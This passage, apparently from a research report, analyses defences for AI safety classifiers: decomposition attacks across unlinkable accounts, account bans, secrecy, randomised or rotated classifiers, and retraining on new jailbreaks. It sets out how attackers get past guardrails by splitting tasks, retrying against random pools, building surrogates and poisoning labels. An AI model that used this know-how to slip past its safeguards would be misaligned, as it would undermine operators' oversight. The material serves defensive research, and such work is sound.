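Grouping queries by content or account works only if an attacker's queries have something in common or the operator can tell which accounts belong together. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) study what remains possible when neither condition holds. The attacker splits a harmful task into requests that harmless people also make, and sends each one from an identity that the service can't connect to the others.

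If three accounts each ask for one part of such a task, they may belong to one attacker who combines the answers elsewhere, or to three strangers who each need one part. The service receives the same requests in both cases, so a rule based only on those requests can't tell the two cases apart. A more accurate classifier wouldn't help, because the requests don't show where the answers go.

The operator can still stop the attack by refusing one of the parts to everyone. Suppose that during the attack, harmless users ask for the first part 40 times, the second 25 times and the third 10 times. Refusing the third part stops the attack at a cost of 10 wrongful refusals. If the operator does this only half the time, chosen at random, the expected cost is 5 and the attacker succeeds half the time. For an attacker who tries each part once, the researchers prove that the lowest achievable success rate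 is

max(0, 1 − B/D)

B is the number of harmless requests the operator is willing to refuse, and D (10 in this example) is the number it must refuse to stop every attack.

An operator can stop attacks while refusing far fewer harmless requests if it can recognise harmless users. In the researchers' collection of 91 programming tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same functions, stopping every attack meant refusing 17.5% of the harmless requests if everyone arrived under a new identity. If harmless users kept returning under identities the service knew, the operator could treat newcomers with more suspicion and refuse only about 0.8%.

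Retries remove most of that advantage. With wrongful refusals capped at 1%, an attacker in the favourable case succeeded 37% of the time with two tries at each part, and 92% of the time with 16. An attacker who is refused knows to try again, but the operator can't tell whether the refusal stopped an attacker or a stranger.

The researchers then tested ten policies, including a baseline with no defence, allowing each to refuse at most 1% of harmless requests for the same functions and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. None stopped the attacks within those limits. On kinds of task that were new to the defences, the attacker succeeded at least 99% of the time on the first attempt and always within two. Those figures apply when harmless requests for the same functions outnumber the attacker's by nearly 12 to 1. When the numbers were equal, the best policy within the limits held the attacker's success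 rate to 40% on the first attempt and 84% within five.

One of the policies, an adaptation of Brown and colleagues' monitor, blocked nothing at the threshold chosen in advance. This is weak evidence about the original monitor, because four of the language-model judges, apparently including this one, read only the first 400 characters of each request. In most of the harmless requests, the question came after that point.

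Sun and colleagues' result applies more directly to copying a classifier than to searching for a jailbreak. Someone copying a classifier sends varied, ordinary-looking prompts and trains a surrogate on the verdicts. They can send a fixed batch from many accounts, with little to connect one query to the next. A jailbreak search produces flags and close variants that harmless users seldom send, and the result doesn't rule out catching it. A monitor could therefore easily stop automated jailbreak searches but miss the copying entirely.

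### What account bans cost an attacker

Companies already close accounts, and Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists banning the accounts involved as a standard step after an investigation. If each account were closed after ten flags, UK AISI's search would need 33,000 accounts, on the earlier assumption that it drew 330,000 flags, one for every two queries.

A lower limit also catches harmless users sooner. The last two columns of the table show how many queries an ordinary user and a biologist can send, on average, before reaching the limit. The ordinary user's queries are flagged at a rate of 0.05%, which Anthropic reported for its production traffic, and the biologist's at 5%, which is an invented figure.

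| Flags before an account closes | Accounts the search needs | Queries before an ordinary user reaches the limit | Queries before the biologist does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3,300 | 200,000 | 2,000 |
| 10 | 33,000 | 20,000 | 200 |
| 3 | 110,000 | 6,000 | 60 |

With a limit of ten flags, the biologist could lose her account within weeks. Counting only recent flags would help most users, but not someone whose everyday work is close to the boundary.

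The number of accounts matters mainly because opening them costs money. If each costs a dollar, 33,000 accounts add $33,000 to a search whose queries cost about $330. That would stop most individuals, but not a well-funded organisation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three rival AI developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to send Claude more than 16 million messages, or about 670 per account. The developers wanted to train their own models on Claude's answers, not to probe its classifiers, but their campaigns show that companies can obtain tens of thousands of accounts.

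Operators can make such networks less productive. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data these campaigns collect by around 90% to 99%. If a network that size turned to probing and lost the same share of its queries, it would have between 160,000 and 1.6 million left. UK AISI's search needed 660,000 queries, so a similar search could succeed after a 90% reduction but fail after a 99% reduction.

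### Identity checks, privacy and harmless users

Requiring an identity check raises the price of an account much more than requiring a phone number or email address. Sun and colleagues list payment, rate limits, privacy-preserving credentials and reliable linkage between identities among the possible remedies, but note that such measures restrict access and can be evaded. A privacy-preserving credential would let people prove that they hold a valid identity without revealing whose it is. An ordinary identity check gives the operator a record of who asked what, including questions about illness, sexuality or politics. Some people would stop asking such questions, and others lack the documents to pass the check.

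A cluster monitor can group queries without knowing who sent them, but it still poses a privacy risk because it has to keep their content to compare each new conversation with those of other users. Chen and colleagues point out that keeping queries longer than necessary creates a risk, and their detector stores only short encodings. Blacklight's hashes reveal even less, but they match small pieces of an image, and a reworded request would share few pieces with the original. Brown and colleagues' judge needs the text of earlier conversations, so their monitor can't rely on hashes or embeddings alone.

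Deleting the query history sooner protects users' privacy but makes it easier for an attacker to wait out the monitor. In Chen and colleagues' example, an attack sets off the detector 97 times and the operator keeps queries for 100 hours. An attacker who let the history expire after each detection would need 9,700 hours, more than a year. With a 24-hour history, the same attack would take about 97 days.

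The operator can limit the damage by matching each measure to the strength of the evidence. A suspicious cluster could trigger closer review of new requests without blocking them. After several flags, the operator could ask for identification instead of closing the account. A biologist could then verify her identity and continue, while someone with 33,000 accounts would need 33,000 identities. Most users would never face a check, but outside auditors often would because their queries look like probing, so the operator would have to exempt their registered accounts from the monitor.

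## Hiding the rules and training data, and rotating the classifier

An operator can also keep the details of the classifier secret, or replace the classifier before outsiders have learned enough to exploit it. Secrecy offers limited protection once outsiders can query the classifier, and replacement helps only if the new classifier makes different mistakes.

### What secrecy buys

| What the operator withholds | What an outsider can still do | What secrecy buys |
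| --- | --- | --- |
| Detailed rules | Ask about one subject after another and note the refusals | Some delay, at the expense of harmless users who want to know what is allowed |
| Training examples | Train a surrogate on the classifier's verdicts | Sometimes fewer successful attacks, sometimes nothing |
| Threshold | Find it by binary search | A handful of queries |
| The model used | Recognise a public guard model from a few dozen test prompts | Little for a public model, but a lot if nobody outside has the weights |
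| Private test set | Nothing, because verdicts don't reveal what the operator tests | More honest measurements |

A secret threshold is especially weak protection. The scores of the four-word spam filter run from −2 to 6, so a spammer who knew the weights could find the threshold in at most four queries.

The best evidence on keeping training data secret comes from malware detection. In *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, Rashid and Such (2023) compared attackers who had the detector's training data with attackers who saw only its yes/no answers. When the attackers used surrogate models to prepare malicious files, having the training data helped against weak defences but was less useful than expected against defences that changed their behaviour. Rashid and Such suggest that surrogates trained on a system's answers reflect it better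 than surrogates trained on its training data.

Training data made more difference when attackers altered a file step by step, because they could see from it which features are common in harmless files. The attacks' average success rate rose from 72% to 84.6% on one dataset and from 69% to 91% on another, but fell from 90.3% to 79.6% on a third. An operator can't rely on keeping training data secret to stop attacks, but a weapons classifier's training set may contain harmful answers, which is reason enough not to publish it.

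Keeping a test set private serves a different purpose, which is to keep measurements accurate. If the prompts are public, developers may train on them, deliberately or not, and the classifier will then look better than it is. Even a private set gradually becomes less accurate as a measure if the operator keeps choosing whichever classifier does best on it. Outsiders also have to trust the operator's reported results, unless an independent body holds the set.

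### Kerckhoffs's principle and the attacker's costs

In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Designs leak, and a key is much easier to replace than a design. For a guardrail, this means assuming that attackers know the rules, the training method and the settings. Rashid and Such recovered one hidden setting by sending queries, and they advise defenders to assume that hidden settings will leak.

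Supporters of published rules can add that harmless users need to know what is allowed, and that outsiders can find gaps the operator has missed, as they did with Stable Diffusion's filter. Secrecy may not last anyway. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) mentions a German project in which the public donated data to help reconstruct the secret formula of the credit-scoring company SCHUFA.

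The argument for secrecy starts from the premise that attacking is easier than defending. According to *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025), even bloggers can develop and maintain working jailbreaks, while defences take substantial effort and generalise poorly to other attacks. If so, an operator should welcome any easy measure that makes attackers work harder. The best-guarded systems have since become much harder to break, but delaying attackers still helps there because it gives the operator time to notice the attack.

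A classifier also has no proper equivalent of a cipher's key. An enemy can intercept any number of messages and learn practically nothing about a good cipher's key, but outsiders can learn a little about a classifier's boundary from every verdict. An operator who publishes the design therefore can't rely on a secret that stays safe while the classifier is in use.

The two positions can be reconciled, because Kerckhoffs's principle only requires that an operator not depend on a design's secrecy, not that the operator publish the design. An operator can let testers who know how the guardrail works attack it, and still withhold whatever harmless users don't need. It is harder to decide how much detail to publish about the rules, since they help both harmless users and attackers. Naming the blocked subjects and the exemptions probably reveals little, because an outsider can find most of them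 by sending requests. Publishing pairs of nearly identical requests that fall on opposite sides of the line reveals much more.

### How hiding a classifier can hurt the operator

Ghalme and colleagues also prove that secrecy can make a classifier less accurate. They work in strategic classification, which studies people who change their behaviour to get a favourable decision, such as loan applicants who open extra credit cards. They define

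price of opacity = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

where f is the bank's classifier and f̂ is the applicants' estimate of it. The bank's error rate is err(f, f̂) when applicants adapt to their estimate, and err(f, f) when they know the real classifier and adapt to that.

Suppose a bank wants to lend to everyone whose true credit score is at least 50, and applicants can inflate their scores by up to 10 points. The bank therefore sets the bar at 60. If applicants know the bar, only those with a true score of at least 50 can reach it, so the bank makes no mistakes. But if they think the bar is 58, just two points too low, an applicant with a score of 55 inflates it only to 58, and one with 59 doesn't inflate it at all. The bank then rejects every qualified applicant whose true score is below 60.

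The price of opacity is always positive when secrecy changes the outcome for a share of people more than twice the open classifier's error rate. Secrecy can only correct decisions that the open classifier gets wrong, so if more than twice that many outcomes change, most of the changes must be new mistakes. When secrecy changes fewer outcomes than that, the price can be negative.

Ghalme and colleagues tested secrecy using 20,222 loan requests from the lending site Prosper and simulated applicants who learned from other people's results. Secrecy lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen few decisions, and still by about 4 points when they had seen 4,096. Applicants with few social connections were at a disadvantage because they had fewer decisions to learn from.

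The result only partly applies to guardrails. In this model, secrecy changes outcomes only by turning approvals into rejections. For a guardrail, this means blocking some requests that would otherwise have got through, both harmless ones and attacks. The price of opacity counts a blocked homework question and a missed weapons request as equally bad, which few operators would accept. The theorem is therefore a good argument for telling harmless users how to stay on the allowed side, but it doesn't show that secrecy lets more attacks through.

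### Choosing between classifiers at random

Even if the rules and training data stay secret, outsiders can learn more about where the classifier draws its line as they collect more of its answers. An operator might therefore vary the classifier, either by replacing it at intervals (rotation) or by picking one at random from a pool for each query. Security researchers call both approaches moving-target defences.

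Suppose the operator of the spam filter adds a second filter with the weights of "free" and "prize" swapped:

score = 3 × free + 2 × prize + 1 × click − 2 × meeting

A message with "free" and "click" scores 3 on the original filter and 4 on the new one, so choosing between them at random stops it half the time. A message with "free", "prize" and "meeting" scores 3 on both and always gets through, so adding the second filter doesn't fix this shared weakness.

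Vorobeychik and Li worked out how much random choice hinders copying. If two classifiers disagree on a share Δ of inputs, and the operator uses one of them with probability p, the best copy has an error rate of

Δ × min(p, 1 − p)

Two filters that are each wrong on 1% of messages can disagree on at most 2%. If the system picks between them at random with equal probability, the best copy is therefore wrong on at most 1% of messages. In tests on the Enron emails, randomisation made copies noticeably less accurate when the filters had little training data. With more data, the two filters became more alike and this effect faded.

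One might expect the best mix to lean towards the better classifier, say 70 to 30. In Vorobeychik and Li's basic model, it never does. The operator should split evenly if

β × Δ > (1 − β) × (ε1 − ε2)

and otherwise always use the better classifier. Here ε1 and ε2 are the error rates of the worse and the better classifier, and β, from 0 to 1, is the importance of hindering copies compared with avoiding ordinary mistakes. Take error rates of 3% and 1%, with disagreement on 4% of messages. If the operator cares equally about both aims, the left side is 2% and the right side 1%, so it should split evenly. If β is 0.3, the left side is 1.2% and the right side 1.4%, so it should use only the better filter.

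Against attackers who tailor an input to one classifier, the best policy is always to use each classifier half the time. Against indiscriminate attacks, such as most spam, it is usually best to use only the more accurate classifier. Jailbreaks are closer to tailored attacks, but splitting evenly may help very little against them. In the model, an input tailored to one classifier gets past an even split with probability 1 − Δ/2, which is 98% when the two classifiers disagree on 4% of inputs (Δ = 0.04). This assumes that they disagree about tailored inputs as often as about ordinary ones, so the real figure could be higher or lower. An input that fools both classifiers always gets through.

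Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, replaced that assumption with an exact condition. Let η1 and η2 be the shares of inputs that an attacker can alter to fool each classifier. Let q be the share for which the attacker can fool either classifier but can't fool both with the same alteration. Random choice beats the better classifier only if q is larger than the difference between η1 and η2. An even split then reduces the attacker's success rate to

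(η1 + η2 − q) / 2

If an attacker can fool each of two classifiers on 40% of inputs and q is 10%, the split lowers the rate to 35%. If the attacker can instead fool one of them on 55%, the operator should drop that classifier.

### Tests on images and malware

Dbouk and Shanbhag tested pools of image classifiers that they had trained to fail on different alterations. Under attack, a pool of five small networks classified 47.4% of images correctly, compared with 42.0% for a single network. A pool of four larger networks reached 52.1%, compared with 48.7%. The gains were modest, and training the networks separately from different starting points was enough to achieve most of them.

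Larger claims have not held up. An earlier method for building random pools reportedly improved on a single classifier by about 15%. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022), Dbouk and Shanbhag found that the pool did worse than the single classifier under an attack designed for such pools. Their later theory explains that including one of the pool's two members could not help because the attacker could fool it on every input.

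*Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks* (Yang, 2018) reported that randomisation made spam and network intrusion classifiers more robust. But attackers can adapt to randomness. In *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018), simulated attackers raised their success rate by 16.7% by sending each probe several times and discarding any that got inconsistent answers.

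Rashid and Such ran the broadest comparison. They tested four moving-target defences, along with voting systems and a single hardened model, on two collections of Android software and one of Windows software. The attackers saw only yes/no answers and didn't know they faced a moving target.

| Dataset | Attacks prepared on surrogates: highest evasion rate | Step-by-step attacks: average evasion rate |
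| --- | --- | --- |
| DREBIN (Android) | 96.3% | 72% |
| AndroZoo (Android) | 96.1% | 90.3% |
| SLEIPNIR (Windows) | 42.3% | 69% |

The step-by-step attacks needed fewer than 100 to 150 queries against most of the defences. The Windows figures are lower partly because attackers there could add features to a file but not remove any.

Some of the moving target defences rarely changed models, or changed them predictably. MTDeep calculated the best mix of its models, and the result was always to use just one. DeepMTD created new models only when it had been idle for a while. Morphence replaced its models after a fixed number of queries, which Rashid and Such estimated by sending the same file thousands of times and watching for the verdict to change. An attacker who knows that number can finish before the replacement, so Rashid and Such recommend that the timing should not depend only on what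 users do.

Morphence and the fourth defence, StratDef, did better. Rashid and Such, who designed StratDef, credit the two defences' more varied models and less predictable behaviour. On AndroZoo, attacks prepared on surrogates got past StratDef less than 1% of the time, although step-by-step attacks succeeded much more often. Files that got past StratDef on AndroZoo worked on only 53.5% of repeated attempts, but if attempts are independent, an attacker who tries such a file twice has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once.

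Veto voting, in which every model checks the file and any one of them can flag it, resisted attacks well on all three datasets. But it produced many more false positives than most of the other defences.

### Very little evidence on guardrails

Few tests have rotated language-model guardrails or chosen among them at random, and the available evidence is indirect. Yao and colleagues suggest changing guardrail policies over time to defend against their own copying attack, but didn't test the idea. The survey *Guardians and Offenders* (2025) mentions a 2023 study in which choosing at random among several language models cut the attack success rate from 37.5% to 0%. That study varied the model that answers rather than the classifier that checks it, and the models of 2023 are long out of date.

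*DARWIN* (2026) gives some idea of how attacks carry over between versions of a guard model. The researchers trained a guard and an automated attacker against each other, then tested attackers and guards from different stages. An attacker with 150 strategies succeeded 84% of the time against the guard from the 50-strategy stage, while later guards resisted earlier attackers better. An operator who rotates back to an old classifier may therefore expose it to attacks that didn't exist when it was trained. (Retraining on new attacks is the subject of the next section.)

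### How much an attacker keeps after each change

A simple model shows why the difference between successive classifiers matters so much. Suppose an attacker gets 20,000 answers a day and needs 600,000, slightly fewer than UK AISI's search used against Anthropic's classifiers. Against a fixed classifier, this takes 30 days. Now let the operator replace the classifier every week, and let r be the share of the attacker's knowledge that still applies to the new one. The attacker collects 140,000 answers a week, so usable knowledge at the end of week n is

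K(n) = r × K(n − 1) + 140,000

Over time, this approaches 140,000 / (1 − r).

| Share carried over (r) | Limit of usable knowledge | When the attacker reaches 600,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 140,000 | Never |
| 0.5 | 280,000 | Never |
| 0.7 | 467,000 | Never |
| 0.8 | 700,000 | In week 9 |
| 0.9 | 1,400,000 | In week 6 |
| 1 | None | In week 5 |

Replacing the classifier weekly stops this attacker only if r is below about 0.77. If r is 0.8, it roughly doubles the time the attack takes, and if r is 0.9, it adds less than two weeks.

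Both sides can change the other numbers. At r = 0.5, an attacker with enough accounts to collect 43,000 answers a day would eventually succeed. An operator who replaced the classifier daily could limit the attacker's knowledge to the equivalent of 100,000 answers even at r = 0.8, but would need a sufficiently different classifier every day.

The value of r is probably high for most replacements an operator could make with little effort. Changing only the threshold leaves the order of the scores intact, so nearly everything the attacker has learned still applies. Retraining the same model on the same data changes more, but related models tend to share weaknesses. *Morphence-2.0* (2022) describes a pool of image classifiers derived from one parent. It notes that an attack on one usually works on the others, and therefore retrains each on different data. Even guard models from different developers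 often fail on the same prompts, as Young's test showed.

The classifiers can differ only so much, because they all have to enforce the same policy accurately. Almost all of what an outsider learns about which subjects the operator blocks therefore stays true from one week to the next. Rotation can only hide the classifiers' mistakes and the exact position of the boundary, which matter most to someone looking for a gap.

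An operator can estimate r for its own classifiers by giving a test team 600,000 answers from the old classifier and counting how many fewer queries the team then needs against the new one. If the team needs 300,000 fewer, r is 0.5. The estimate will depend on the attack, because answers are less interchangeable than in the model. For example, a finished jailbreak either still works after the change or doesn't.

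Hiding a classifier that keeps changing can also hurt the operator, because people adapt to old versions. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) models people as responding to a weighted average of past classifiers, in which each version counts γ times as much as the one that replaced it. Compared with announcing every new classifier, hiding it can multiply the worst-case number of mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), which is 5 at γ = 0.8. For a guardrail, some of those mistakes would affect developers who had adjusted their software to last month's boundary.

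### The costs of changing classifiers

Users would mainly notice rotation as inconsistent results. A biologist's question might be allowed one Monday and refused the next, and if the classifier is picked at random from a pool for each request, she could get both results within a minute. She can't learn what is allowed if the line keeps moving. A developer can't tell whether a new refusal comes from a change in their own software or in the classifier.

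Every new classifier also needs testing before it goes live. Automated checks for false positives take fairly little work, but testing by people takes much more. Anthropic's final system received an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks, and repeating that for a new classifier every week would take about 43 people working full time. An operator would probably test most versions less thoroughly, which would raise the risk of deploying a bad one. If each new classifier had a 2% chance of a serious flaw, an operator who changed it weekly would have a 65% chance of deploying at least one flawed classifier within a year.

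When each query goes to a classifier picked at random from a pool, an attacker can reach the weakest one by retrying. Suppose a jailbreak always beats one of five classifiers and never beats the others. Each attempt has a 20% chance of success, so someone who sends it ten times has an 89% chance of getting through at least once. If the operator had used any of the other four alone, all ten attempts would have failed. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until their parents give in. A randomized classifier that is right about an input with probability p is right N times in a row with probability p^N, whereas a fixed classifier gives the same verdict every time.

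Lucas and colleagues recommend avoiding randomness where possible, partly because it makes a defence harder to evaluate. They compared three randomised image defences with fixed versions that used the same random numbers every time. Two were about equally robust either way. The third classified 88% of images correctly under attack when random, 67% when fixed, and 83% when it alternated between two sets of random numbers. A small amount of variation may provide most of the benefit.

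An operator who still wants a pool can assign each account one classifier for a week instead of drawing a new one for every query. Retries from the same account go to the same classifier, and users get more consistent answers. An attacker with 20 accounts would still have about a 99% chance of having at least one assigned to the weakest of five classifiers.

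## Refreshing the training data with new attacks

Besides rotation, which replaces one set of mistakes with another, an operator can try to remove the mistakes by retraining the classifier on attacks that got past it. Anthropic first trains its classifiers on examples that a language model writes from a list of rules, and a refresh adds examples of attacks made since then.

A classifier slowly gets worse if nobody refreshes it. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) sorted about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023 by date. They trained a detector on the first month and didn't update it. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

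### One round of the loop

Suppose users of the four-word spam filter complain about advertisements that contain only "free" and "click", which score 3 and get through. A refresh then takes six steps:

1. Find the failure. The operator collects some of the advertisements.
2. Generate variants. A language model writes more spam with the two words, and also harmless messages that use them, such as "Are you free tonight? Click here for the menu."
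3. Check the labels, because the model may have written spam when asked for a harmless message.
4. Retrain. Raising the weight of "click" from 1 to 2 lifts the advertisements to 4, so the filter flags them.
5. Test for regressions. The filter still catches all the old spam, but the dinner invitation now scores 4 as well. The operator rejects this version and adds a fifth word, "menu", with a weight of −1.
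6. Deploy the new filter, which works until a spammer discovers "menu".

Peng, Michael and colleagues tested an early form of this loop in *Rapid Response* (2024). They took one successful example of each of six kinds of jailbreak, had a language model write 1,000 variants per kind, and fine-tuned Llama Guard 2 on the variants and on harmless chats. Averaged over three chatbots, the success rate fell by 99.6% for new attacks of the same kinds and by 93.6% for altered versions that the researchers had prepared to imitate an attacker's next move.

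When the researchers trained on the six examples alone, about 12% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 1.3% when they added the generated variants. They also had a language model write text-matching patterns to filter out the attacks. The patterns worked well on attacks of the same kinds but much less well on the altered ones.

Peng and colleagues assume that the operator can recognise a successful jailbreak after it happens. They point out that a fast repair is little help if a single harmful answer can cause great damage. They also say that attackers who know about the loop may design attacks to exploit it, though they didn't test this.

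### Sangfor's production loop

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that has run since April 2026 at Sangfor, a Chinese security company. The loop updates a small guard model, with 1.7 billion parameters, that checks requests and answers for Sangfor's customers.

A round starts when the guardrail misses a familiar harm in a new disguise or a new kind of harm in ordinary wording. Sangfor's blue team, its defensive security staff, collects new disguises from customers, internal exercises, research papers and forums. Sangfor learns of new kinds of harm mostly from customers, such as a bank that notices the guardrail letting through requests for gambling help.

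To find harms that nobody has reported, the system gives each conversation a novelty score:

novelty = average of (1 − similarity) over the 10 most similar training examples

Similarity here means cosine similarity between embeddings. A conversation counts as novel if it scores higher than 99% of the training examples. Once 30 novel conversations form a cluster, the blue team decides whether they represent a new harm, a harmless change in what people ask, or noise. For either kind of failure, the team passes along a description and at least 30 examples.

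Language models then generate about 4,000 new examples, half harmful and half harmless, usually in both Chinese and English. If the attack is a new disguise, the models apply it to plain requests from a pool of more than 100,000. They disguise harmless requests too, so that the guard model doesn't learn to block the disguise itself. If the attack involves a new kind of harm, every harmless example is about the same subject as the harmful ones. In the gambling round, one harmless example is a question about how banks can detect illegal flows of money.

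The validation step checks the format and label of each example. A betting guide and a warning against gambling share most of their words, so the system judges labels by rules taken from the blue team's description. It also checks that, across the batch, a new disguise appears with all ten of Sangfor's categories of harm and 20–30% of the harmless examples lie close to the boundary. It sends faulty examples back for repair.

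Next, the system rebalances the batch towards the deployed model's errors. The model classifies each example eight times. An example counts as hard if the model gets it wrong at least once or if its average confidence is 80% or lower. The system keeps every hard example. For the label the model already handles better, it also keeps up to half as many easy examples as hard ones, and for the other label, up to a quarter as many.

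In the gambling round, the old model mostly erred by letting harmful requests through. The reported totals imply 1,520 hard examples with the harmful label and 560 with the harmless one. The system therefore added 380 easy harmful examples (1,520 × 0.25) and 280 easy harmless ones (560 × 0.5), for a total of 2,740. Ming and colleagues compared this mix with several alternatives:

| Examples used for the gambling round | Number | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged |
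| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 0 | 42.6% | 17.8% |
| The whole batch | 4,000 | 96.9% | 2.0% |
| Hard examples only | 2,080 | 89.9% | 8.8% |
| Sangfor's mix | 2,740 | 98.9% | 1.5% |
| The same mix with the two rates swapped | 2,980 | 96.6% | 8.0% |

Leaving out the easy examples clearly hurts performance. But Sangfor's mix is not clearly better than the whole batch, because their false positives differ by only two messages out of 399. In a later round on role-play, the mix and the whole batch performed almost identically. The mix's main benefit is a smaller training set, which matters because every round retrains on everything kept from earlier rounds.

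Each round starts again from the original base model, so Sangfor can discard a bad round without a trace. The F1 scores of the retrained model determine what happens next:

- If it scores below 90 on the new threat, the system generates new data.
- If it scores at least 95, and its score on every earlier threat has dropped by 5 points or less, the system deploys it.
- In all other cases, the model gets an extra stage of reinforcement learning, which penalises missed attacks more than false positives.

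If a second attempt fails too, people take over. Two of the six rounds that the paper follows needed the extra stage.

### What faster repairs achieve

A round takes about 16 hours, or 24 with the extra stage, and about two of those hours are human work. Sangfor's staff used to need 40 to 90 hours per threat. Between April and June 2026, the loop resolved 14 of 15 threats without a person taking over, although a person confirmed each threat at the start. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data, which the models that generate the examples handle poorly.

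The 16 hours don't include the time the operator takes to notice an attack, which may matter more. Suppose, using invented figures, that attackers need 30 hours to find each new gap and the operator needs five days to notice it. If the repair then takes 90 hours, the attackers have a working gap 88% of the time. Cutting the repair to 16 hours lowers this only to 82%. If the operator noticed in five hours, the same cut would lower it from 76% to 41%.

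Sangfor's results also show how much each refresh helps against later threats. The table gives F1 scores, with the threats in the order they arrived.

| Threat | Original model | Just before its own round | Just after its own round | After all six rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| False territorial claims | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
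| Dangerous safety advice | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Requests disguised as mathematics | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

The model lost almost nothing it had already learned. But the earlier rounds raised the score on the next threat by only 3 to 11 points, while the round aimed at that threat raised it by 11 to 74. Sangfor chose these threats because they had got past the model, so low starting scores were expected. The small gains from earlier rounds still suggest that the loop mostly fixes one weakness at a time and does little to make the model harder to fool in general.

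Ming and colleagues also tested the final model on reproductions of three published attacks, where its F1 scores were between 92 and 97. These test sets contain no harmless prompts, so F1 is 2R / (1 + R), where R is the share of attacks caught. F1 is therefore higher than R, and by this formula the model caught about 86%, 89% and 94% of the attacks in the three sets.

### Three other ways to update

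*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) updates its classifier whenever an input looks unfamiliar. It compares the classifier's internal representation of the input with the averages for safe and unsafe training prompts. An input counts as unfamiliar if it is farther from both averages than nearly all the training prompts are. The classifier is a version of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

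They tested it on 1,050 prompts of ten known jailbreak types and 954 ordinary prompts. It flagged 95.5% of the jailbreaks and about 3.5% of the ordinary prompts as unfamiliar. It typically reached its best detection rate for a new type after two updates.

A classifier that learned to block anything unfamiliar would have passed the test, because all the training prompts were jailbreaks and all the harmless test prompts were in an ordinary style. The trigger also misses harmful content in ordinary wording. When Ming and colleagues ran the system on their own threats, it never reacted to the false territorial claims or the dangerous safety advice.

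*DARWIN* trains a guard and an automated attacker against each other rather than waiting for outsiders to attack. Its guard started as Qwen3Guard-8B and went through 20 rounds of training, each with 500 examples, 450 of them harmless. On nine public test sets, it caught an average of 95.0% of harmful prompts, compared with 84.7% for the original Qwen3Guard. A guard trained on a fixed set of attacks from the finished attacker caught 89.6%. Having the same attacker target the current guard in every round raised this to 92.5%. Letting the attacker also keep developing new strategies in response to the guard added the remaining 2.5 points.

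*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compares prompts and answers with collections of known jailbreaks, attack techniques and harmful answers. Instead of retraining a model, it regularly adds material from public datasets and research papers to these collections. If the check on prompts misses an attack but the check on answers catches it, the system adds that prompt too.

The researchers tested it with more than 1,400 harmful prompts on ChatGLM3-6B, Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5-turbo. They chose these chatbots, which are years out of date, because weak built-in safeguards make the guard's own contribution easier to see. With ChatGLM3-6B, the system detected 93.9% of attacks and flagged 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts, while Llama Guard 4 detected 72.0% and flagged 0.1%. When the system started with empty collections, its check on prompts improved from 3.3% to 80.0% after about 90 attacks.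 However, the system is slow, taking 6.8 seconds on average to check a prompt.

### How a refresh goes wrong

A classifier trained on new attacks can start blocking harmless prompts that resemble them. *DARWIN* measured this on the harmless half of JBB-Behaviors, where the prompts are close in subject to harmful ones. Its guard let through 80% of these prompts, compared with nearly everything in six ordinary test sets. A version trained without disguising the harmless examples let through 59%, and a version trained without any harmless examples let through 25%. An operator should check for this problem on harmless prompts that share the new attack's subject or style, because the overall refusal rate may barely change.

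Retraining can also make a classifier forget what it learned earlier. In the GPT-2 experiments, Yang and colleagues found that the F1 score on ordinary prompts was 80% after updating all the parameters and 85% after updating only a few. They also trained one classifier on all ten jailbreak types in a row and concluded that it could still detect the earlier ones. But they tested each type after the updates for that type, so the result doesn't show whether the classifier still caught the first type after learning the tenth.

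Sangfor avoids most forgetting by retraining on all its saved examples, but its deployment rule compares each version only with the one before, so a score of 97 could fall to 72 in five rounds without breaking the rule. This didn't happen in the six published rounds. Also comparing each new version's score with the best earlier score would prevent such a gradual decline.

Labels are another weak point, especially if the classifier supplies its own, because every attack it misses then enters the training data as a harmless example. Piet and colleagues retrained their detector every week, using its own verdicts as labels. It caught 99.7% of jailbreaks at a 0.1% false-positive rate, as many as when it was retrained on human labels. Without retraining, it caught 95.8%. But this worked only because the first month of human labels had made the detector accurate. When they started with a single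 week of labels, the detector did slightly worse with retraining than without it (97.5% against 98.0%, at a 1% false-positive rate).

An attacker who knows that the operator trains on user reports could corrupt the labels on purpose, by reporting harmless questions as attacks to get a subject blocked for everyone. If the operator generates variants of each report, one false report adds many wrong labels. In *Rapid Response*, each reported example produced 1,000 new ones, and at Sangfor each of the 30 examples accounts for about 130.

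Ming and colleagues argue that human confirmation makes their loop hard to poison, but they report no test of this. Chang and colleagues let their system choose public datasets partly by popularity and add them without human review, so an attacker might get a poisoned dataset added by making it popular. They acknowledge that attackers could manipulate the system, but their tests didn't include poisoned data.

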